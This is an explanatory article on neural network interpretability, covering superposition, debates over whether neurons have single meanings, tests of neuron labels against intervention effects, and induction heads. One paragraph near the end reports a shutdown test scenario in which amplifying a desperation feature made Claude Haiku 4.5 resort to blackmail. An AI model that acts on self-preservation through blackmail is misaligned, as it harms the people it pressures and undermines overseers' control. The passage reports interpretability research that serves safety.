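Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training produces such codes in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their basic network has to squeeze n features through a smaller number m of hidden values and then reconstruct them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Here x lists the n features, h holds the m hidden values, and each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ close to x, giving more weight to errors on important features. The experimenters choose how sparse the features are, meaning how often each one is 0.

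Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the result with two neurons that represent five concepts. The best arrangement is a pentagon, with five directions in the plane 72 degrees apart. To read out a feature, the network measures how far h points in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, its own readout is 1, but its two neighbours on the pentagon get 0.31 each by interference. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes the interference:

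| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 active, raw readout | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 active, raw readout | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first case works, and larger weights would bring 0.69 back up to 1. The second case fails. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the network outputs only feature 2, because the sum of their directions points to the corner between them. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the network outputs "apple" when "dog" and "heart" are active together.

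How useful the pentagon is depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of inputs. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81%. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that when features were dense, the network represented only the m most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other. As the features became sparser, it represented more than m of them, in regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. One of their networks had 400 features and 30 hidden values.

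These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but they can't show that 4e:55 is a case of it. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and their sparsity, whereas nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1. The basic network also doesn't apply a non-linear function to its individual hidden values, so they resemble a transformer's residual stream more than its neurons. Later in the paper, Elhage and colleagues add a ReLU to the hidden layer and find that small networks can also compute in superposition.

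*Polysemanticity* and *superposition* are also different claims, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them. Suppose a linear layer has two features, fur and wheels, and two neurons, one equal to fur + wheels and the other to fur − wheels. Both neurons are polysemantic, although the layer has as many neurons as features.

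### The V-shape reading

Cammarata withdraws both examples in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability startup Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. He writes that he and Olah found the car-and-dog circuit in 2019, that it was the only such circuit they showed, and that he never saw another. They had assumed that later neurons recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". He thinks the connections from the car detector to the dog neurons are ordinary generalization, in which neurons reuse useful earlier features.

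That is a problem for the original argument. A code stores information only if something decodes it, so Olah and colleagues needed to show that the circuit both spreads information out and reads it back, and they had shown only the first.

Cammarata offers a simpler interpretation of 4e:55, that it detects a V shape. He reached it by looking again at a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and asking what one thing the neuron might detect. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

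Flames and pool tables are good evidence because they are neither cats nor cars, so the old description gives no reason to expect them. The dobermann also helps, because it is an animal whose face does not activate the neuron. It is less obvious how the cat legs in the 2020 description fit. A revision of 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, weakens the claim somewhat. In the revised version, the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

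The connections could help decide between these versions. A neuron that detects the V shape itself should get most of its excitation from units for slanted edges that meet at a point, and a plain drawing of a V should activate it. If the excitation comes mainly from units for cat eyes and windscreens, 4e:55 is closer to a union of two cases, like the last unit of the dog-head circuit. In that case, the shared shape explains why the network put the two together. Cammarata and his colleagues did both kinds of test on the curve detectors.

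In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's finding that InceptionV1 has over a hundred such neurons, each tuned to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Cammarata finds them by asking how he would describe a neuron to someone without using groups of nouns.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's general explanation for neurons with several apparent meanings is recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one thing during training and then branches out to related things. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but its training history shows that "diy" connects them.

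This account and superposition differ on which features should share a neuron. Under superposition, they should be features that rarely occur together, because those rarely interfere with each other, and they need not be related in any other way. If neurons grow offshoots, the features that share a neuron should be similar and may often occur together, as "diy" and "do it yourself" do. The two accounts also differ on the effect of network size. A smaller network has less room, so under superposition its neurons should each mix more features.

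Cammarata trained networks to check this. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 has almost no easily interpretable neurons. He judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable in a network with a later, improved design and the same size and training data. He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly legible to him. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Cammarata concludes that poor network design, made worse by weak tools, caused most of the difficulty in interpreting neurons. When he retrained the original design and tracked its least legible neurons, they had expanded to cover neighbouring features rather than arbitrary mixtures.

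This comparison is the best evidence in the essay because it changes one suspected cause and holds others fixed. Its weakness is that a researcher who hopes to find interpretable neurons judged which ones were "easily interpretable". The comparison would be more convincing if the judges hadn't known which network each neuron came from.

### Counting neurons with one meaning

The claims about language models come with percentages, which are easy to misread:

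| Network | Units judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation accounts for over half of the variation in 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | 500 random neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | neuron poles, in preliminary audits | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project Cammarata started, in which GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron. As Mowshowitz stresses, the 1.7% in that row and the later 90% are not directly comparable. They come from different models and measure different things. A neuron can have one main function even if nobody has described it well enough to predict half of the variation in its activation.

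The 70% figure is at least for the same model as the 1.7% figure. With a random sample of 500, its sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could change it much more.

The "poles" in the last row come from the design of neurons in recent language models. A ReLU neuron's activation cannot fall below 0. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called gate and up, and multiplies them:

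a = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. If gate is 4 and up is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If up is −2 instead, it is about −7.9. If gate is −4, the activation is only about 0.14 in size, whether up is 2 or −2. The neuron adds its fixed pattern to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. The positive and negative extremes are its poles, and quite different texts may produce them.

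Counting poles gives a higher percentage with one job than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Some of these neurons have two different jobs, one per pole.

Cammarata used AI tools to examine the text on which a neuron is active, and he acknowledges that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen, especially on how weak activations are treated. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If such cases count, fewer neurons have exactly one job, although the jobs still seem related. In small samples that he studied more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a looser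 criterion than having one job.

The tools' mistakes can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. One tool considered only the preceding text, so it assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, which was often responding because "boat" came next. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This case is more persuasive than the V shape because anyone can decode an address and get the same answer. But re-examining just the neurons that look messy can only raise the score, so a fair audit would also re-examine some that look tidy.

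### The technical paper

The essay promised a technical companion, which appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not directly confirm the audit of Qwen3-32B. People can disagree about whether two texts are about the same thing, so instead of asking whether a neuron has one meaning, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier units drive the neuron each time it responds and which later units use its output. They then sorted these small circuits into groups called modes. A neuron's responses to "diy" and "do it yourself" belong to one mode if they have the same causes and effects inside the model.

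Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions.

"Important" here means strong. The model has mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their neurons for each token. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in these layers, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations, the messiest part of a neuron's behaviour, matter little on average, although removing them could still do serious damage on a few kinds of text.

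They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This is easy for a Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. In a more demanding test, the descriptions could be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

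testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results rest on. The behaviour people most want to explain tends to occur on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text might fail there.

### The critics

Some readers called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and says several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

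The objection has force because two things can each resemble a third without resembling each other. "Iy" is close to "diy", and "diy" to "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" share very little, and a long enough chain could connect almost anything. People are also good at finding common themes. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic discussion, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then reveals that Italy makes or grows them all. The example illustrates how seemingly unrelated things can have a hidden theme, but also how easily a clever observer could invent one. Sharkey and colleagues' warning that even an arbitrary direction can seem meaningful applies here too.

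A unifying description is therefore of little use until it predicts something. The results on flames for 4e:55 and decoded addresses for the "pr" neuron partly meet this standard, as do the tests by Tigges and colleagues. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

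Part of the essay has independent support, however. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In a Llama model, one neuron is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though someone reading the prompts would call it polysemantic. Its automatic label, which is based on what activates it, does not mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

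This result supports Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, but it also shows why a list of inputs is a poor way to read them. The John neuron is unified by its effect on later parts of the model.

### Better nodes, and the edges still to explain

If Cammarata is right, neurons would make better nodes for circuits, because researchers could use them without first training a second model to approximate the network, and the weights into and out of each neuron would be exact. Some researchers have already traced circuits this way. The problem of the 25 connections would also shrink. If a neuron's five meanings all stem from one function, and later neurons respond to them in the same way, the weight between two such neurons needs only one explanation.

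Researchers would still have to explain the weights, which far outnumber the neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. Any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which makes about 46 billion possible direct connections, or 150,000 per neuron, not counting those through attention heads. Most are probably negligible, but labeling all 307,200 neurons would not identify the connections that matter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates, according to *Media Monitor*, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top-tier models. That could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one job, because a pole can have one job without being part of a computation that researchers understand.

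Nanda worries about combinations for a related reason. Even if researchers understand some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that their understanding is complete. Hindustan Times gives the silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. The exclusive-or network has the same structure, since neither hidden neuron's label reveals what the pair computes. Shone and Dunlap found a milder version of the problem in factual recall. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact. Cammarata himself expects the parts that contribute to deception to have a structure that nobody will understand without examining it in detail. He also calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own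 mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

Superposition may also remain in the connections even if it disappears from the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a network with superposition everywhere would have too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If so, the neurons at both ends of an edge could be free of superposition while the signal between them shares dimensions with many others, as in the pentagon.

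Connections can also help define the nodes. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron in an image classifier into several "virtual" neurons by finding the circuit behind each of its meanings, and Tigges and colleagues' modes work on a similar principle. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata says he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, and that the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". To answer that question for 4e:55, we would need to find out what later neurons do with the V.

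## Whether labels or connections predict what a unit does

A label such as "V shapes" describes when a neuron is active, but people who want to change a model's behaviour need to know what will happen if they switch the neuron off or force it on. Since 2018 researchers have tested whether the inputs that activate a unit most strongly predict these effects, and in 2026 Anthropic tested whether the unit's connections improve the prediction.

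### Automatic labels and their scores

The best-known automatic labels are the ones OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-2 XL first processed 50,000 pieces of text. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the 20 pieces with the highest activations and wrote a short description. To score the description, GPT-4 then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

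Most descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, even on a test that included the texts with the highest activations. Scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower for neurons from larger models.

A bad label can also get a good score. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but the correlation score tends to favour such labels. OpenAI pointed out that the same label can also fit neurons that do different things. One neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, while another might help count sentences, so switching them off would have quite different effects.

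OpenAI also had a stricter test, the ablation score. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output shifts, compared with the shift from mean ablation. If mean ablation shifts the output by 0.10 and the simulated activations shift it by 0.04, the score is 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6. This test took too much compute to run widely. It also wouldn't resolve the case of the full stops, because a label that predicts every activation gets a perfect ablation score even if nobody who reads it could say what the neuron does to the output.

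### Wrong predictions and missing effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated on 64% of the test phrases that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the test phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

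Inaccurate labels can get high scores because the scoring texts rarely contain the cases they get wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five texts with high activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The label will almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about 2001.

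Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict the neurons' effects on the model's output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, overwriting its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They found no task in which overwriting a single neuron changed the output in this way, so they overwrote groups, up to whole layers. They chose the groups at random, by the labels, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test sentences. On most tasks, the groups chosen by label did about as well as random ones. The groups chosen by activation did much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons, or about 1,300, accounted for 80% of the effect.

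The groups chosen by activation succeeded, but they should have failed too if what activates a neuron had nothing to do with its effect. A good part of the failure therefore comes from labels that describe the activations badly, and more accurate labels might do better.

Several groups have since tried to improve neuron labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives a neuron several descriptions, one for each kind of text that activates it, and revises each against the measured activations. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, replaces the label with a measurement. For a Python construct such as the for loop, a program generates code that contains the loop and other code where "for" appears in a different role, such as inside a comment. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the normal spread of its activations. Wilam generates the code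 twice to see how much the scores change by chance. Although GPT-2 XL's labels were poor, the re-audits of 2026 suggest that strong activations are often easy to describe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found neurons about as interpretable as learned features at their highest activations, but less so across the full range. This work makes descriptions of what activates a neuron more accurate, but an accurate description may still not predict the neuron's effect.

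### Removing the selective neurons

An older experiment bears on this because it needed no labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit of an image classifier was for one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (their sum)

A unit with an average activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time to test whether losing the more selective ones did more damage. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all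 of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

The result has held up in similar networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective neurons from a trained ResNet-50 hurt its accuracy less than removing random ones. But both experiments measure damage over all classes together, which can hide the effect a label predicts. Suppose that removing a dog unit lowers accuracy on dogs by 20 percentage points and has no effect on the other nine classes. Overall accuracy falls by 2 points. Removing an unselective unit that lowers accuracy by 3 points on every class looks more damaging, even though the dog unit's label correctly predicted which class would be affected.

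Experiments that measure each class separately give more mixed results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment in which removing class-selective units did lower accuracy on specific classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit preferred. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 neurons that respond to classical music and jazz, which affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons did. So selectivity sometimes predicts which behaviour will suffer, but not reliably. Morcos and colleagues measured only selectivity for whole classes, so their result may not apply to units such as curve detectors.

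### Why an accurate label can miss the effect

A label is fitted to what activates a unit, while the unit's effect depends on what later units do with its activation. For a small change, the effect on the output is roughly

effect ≈ change in activation × (w1·g1 + w2·g2 + …)

Each w is the weight from the unit into a later unit, and each g is how much the output would change if that later unit's input rose by 1. A label can help predict only the change in activation, not the sum in brackets, which depends on the connections and the current input.

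Suppose two hypothetical neurons both have an activation of 3 on full stops. The first has a weight of 2 into a unit that raises the score for a capitalized word by g = 0.5 per unit of activation, so switching the neuron off changes that score by −3 × 2 × 0.5 = −3. The second has a weight of 2 into a unit that counts sentences. On a prompt that doesn't call for a sentence count, g is 0 for that unit, so switching off the second neuron has no effect. On a prompt that does, the second neuron may matter and the first may not.

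A unit's effect can depend heavily on the current input. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an image generator trained on pictures of churches. Forcing its "door" units on draws a door where one makes sense, but not in the sky. The label and the intervention are the same in both places, so the difference comes from the rest of the picture.

The formula holds only for small changes. It can also give misleading results when other units carry the same information, or when they compensate for a unit that fails, as some attention heads do.

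The clearest recent evidence comes from a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle and replaced their activations with those from a clean version of the image. If these neurons were responsible for the damage speckle does to the reconstruction, the reconstruction should have improved. Instead, it got slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%, where 100% would undo all the damage.

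Singh and Krishna also ranked the neurons in the model's first MLP by the product of the formula's two factors, each neuron's change in activation and its influence on reconstruction quality. Restoring the top 64 recovered 44.1% of the loss on new images. Of this gain, 96.5% remained when the 36 speckle neurons kept their noisy activations. In a separate comparison within the first MLP, restoring the 64 neurons whose activations changed most recovered 29.1%, and restoring random sets recovered at most 5.1%. Knowing how much speckle changes a neuron's activation therefore helps identify which neurons to restore, and also knowing the neuron's influence helps more.

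The 36 neurons and the 64 neurons are mostly in different layers, so the main comparison is uneven. In a follow-up that used equal numbers of neurons in the deeper layers, ranking by both factors recovered 18.8%, while ranking by selectivity recovered −3.1%. Ranking by both factors had an advantage because it used the same score that measured success in the experiment. The result also may not carry over to other tasks. When the model classified land cover, only restoring the whole first MLP gave a clear gain.

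### Labels based on a unit's output

If labels leave out a unit's effect on the model's output, one remedy is to write them from that effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues did this for neurons and learned features in four language models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One of their methods lists the tokens whose logits a unit raises most through its direct connection to the output. Another amplifies the unit and records which tokens' logits change.

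To test a description, they amplified three units in turn, let the model write, and asked a second model which of the three sets of texts fit the description. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2, an open model from Google, the second model chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating inputs and 55 to 57% of the time with those based on outputs. The descriptions based on inputs were better at predicting what activates a unit, and combinations of both kinds did best overall. For units in MLP layers, the best descriptions led to the correct choice only 45 to 50% of the time.

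The two kinds of description can also add to each other. One feature is active mostly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Only together do these descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions in which each description had passed its test. The two descriptions were similar in 41 pairs and had no clear relation in 13.

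In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied steering, which means changing a unit's activation to push the model towards some behaviour. They found that features whose activating tokens match the tokens they promote are rarely the ones that control the output. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model is active on the word "primary". When they activated it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", although "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

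Arad and colleagues turned this into a filter. They amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and keep only features that make their own promoted tokens more likely. They report that this makes steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with earlier published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered features, scores rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, so the filter itself accounts for a smaller gain. The filter tests the intervention directly, which takes little compute and finds useful features but doesn't explain why they work. Features in the middle layers tended to do poorly at both detecting particular words and promoting them. Their effects presumably pass through later units, which a list of promoted tokens does not show.

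### Anthropic's test of downstream connections

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied those later units using features from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces a model's MLP layers with many rarely active features that give nearly the same output. The model answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two of its features are active on the word "green" in similar texts, promote green-related tokens and sit in similar layers, so they are the same by the usual labels. But inhibiting feature B changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting feature A changes nothing.

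Features A and B have different connections. Feature A feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggests that A should matter when the model is asked for a colour's hex code. The model answers 00FF00 when asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting A changes the answer to 0000FF, which is blue. This second experiment is more persuasive because it tests a new effect that the connections suggested and the label "green" did not.

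To rank a feature's connections, Goel and colleagues use a measure called TWERA, short for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It starts from the virtual weight V, which measures how strongly the pattern that one feature adds to the residual stream excites a later one. Many virtual weights are large only on paper, because the two features are never active together. TWERA therefore multiplies V by the earlier feature's average activation, counting most the moments when the later feature is most active:

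TWERA = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

Here a is a feature's activation and E is an average over ordinary text. Suppose a feature has one connection with V = 0.5 to a target that is never active at the same time, and another with V = 0.2 to a target that is active only when the feature's activation is 4. The formula gives 0 for the first connection and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the second.

Goel and colleagues then built ten groups of three to five features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that feature, with different information each time. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking gives 0.5. The last column gives each score as an average place in a group of four.

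| Information about each feature | Score | Place among four |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| These texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| These texts and its downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |

Labels alone did little better than the 2.5 expected by chance, partly because the groups were designed to contain only features that the labels can hardly tell apart. The test therefore measures how much connections help when labels are tied, and does not measure how often labels are enough. Connections improved the ranking by about a quarter of a place. With only ten groups, moving the right feature from last place to first in a single group would improve the score slightly more than that. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting.

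Connections also did not replace labels in this test. Opus always saw the activating texts too, and it could interpret the list of downstream features only because those features had their own descriptions.

Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several of its features relate to desperation, but only one feeds into features for acting on desperation rather than talking about it. That feature was also the only one of them that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. This is a single success, reported without a count of failures. It shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the feature would cause it without amplification.

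### When one unit is enough

Changing a single feature, whether the one for hair, for green or for desperation, changed what the model did, and changing a single neuron can do so too. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, copied the activation of one neuron from a prompt about Sacramento into a prompt about Austin. The logit for "Sacramento" rose by 5.7, and its probability rose from near zero to 15.4%. The post chose the neuron by multiplying its change in activation by its influence on the output, after several other ways of choosing had failed.

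This is consistent with the findings of Huang and colleagues, who required the answer to change completely and did not choose neurons by their influence on the output. But it shows that their failure to find a single effective neuron did not prove that none exists. Such neurons may be rare and hard to recognize from labels.

Even so, steering one feature often changes several. Features in the residual stream can overlap like the five directions of the pentagon in the toy model, so pushing along one also pushes along its neighbours. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how hard they had to push various features to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Features with many close neighbours tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B, but only −0.16 to −0.27 in a Llama model. Khan and colleagues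 think the neighbours help when they promote the same behaviour, in which case part of the effect comes from them rather than from the steered feature.

A single unit is a sufficient explanation for controlling or monitoring a behaviour if changing the unit has the predicted effect on new inputs, equally large changes to other units do not, and the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. Units that act almost directly on the output are the best candidates, because few later units can alter their effect. But a unit that passes these tests may still leave most of the computation unexplained. For example, inhibiting Feature B stops the model from calling grass green, but this doesn't show how the model got from "grass" to "green".

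## Induction heads, a computation that takes two attention heads

Researchers have traced the whole route from input to output for one simple behaviour. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and the word "Mr" comes up again, a language model tends to predict "Dursley". Models can repeat even random sequences that never occurred in training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found that small transformers do this with two attention heads in different layers. The later head, which they called an induction head, depends on the earlier one to find the right place in the text.

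### From one "Mr" to the next

Take the text "Mr Dursley sat down. Mr" and treat each word, and the full stop, as one token. (Real models often cut a name into pieces, and the circuit then copies one piece at a time.)

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one place back from every position and writes what it finds there into the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now contains two facts: this token is "Dursley", and the previous token was "Mr". The stream at "sat" records that the previous token was "Dursley", and so on.
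2. At the second "Mr", the induction head's query matches positions where the previous token was "Mr". Only "Dursley" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

The mark has to be at "Dursley" because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The stream at the first "Mr" cannot contain information about the word after it, so attending there would not help. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

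### Where a head looks and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues studied models that have attention heads but no MLPs, which makes it possible to work out what a head does by multiplying matrices. A matrix is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. Each head has four of them, for queries, keys, values and output. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the match between position i and an earlier position j is

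score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the attention weights A_ij. It then adds to the stream at position i

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what information it moves from them. Researchers can study the two separately and rewrite each as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

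In the first layer, x_j is simply the code for the token at j, written e_j. A previous-token head with output-value matrix P changes it to

x_j = e_j + P e_(j−1)

if the head puts all its attention one place back and we ignore the other heads. Putting this into the keys of the second head gives

score(i, j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK P e_(j−1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, and the second compares it with the token before j. The second term exists only because the first head's output enters the second head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. Heads can also compose through queries or values, and the formula leaves out what the first head adds to the query. The pair performs induction if the combined matrix W_QK P gives a high score when the current token and the token before j are the same.

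Suppose the second term is 5 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise, and the first term is always 0. The second "Mr" can attend to six positions, and "Dursley" gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5) = 97% of the attention. If a match scored only 2, "Dursley" would get 60%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that this softer matching can also be useful. It lets the circuit mix exact matches with shorter matches and general frequencies, as older statistical language models did to handle sequences they had never seen.

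Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check the account against trained weights. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, which both copying and matching require. In their two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching. The way they selected these heads didn't guarantee this result, because they selected for large composition with the previous-token head, and a large composition could have been negative. Eigenvalues are an imperfect measure, since a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some tokens.

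### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the keys contain no information about previous tokens, so only the first term of the score is left. In "Mr Dursley met Mrs Potter. Mr", the score for each name depends on how the model's weights pair "Mr" with that name. Swapping the names would not change their scores, apart from any effect of position, so the head cannot distinguish the name that followed "Mr" from the one that followed "Mrs".

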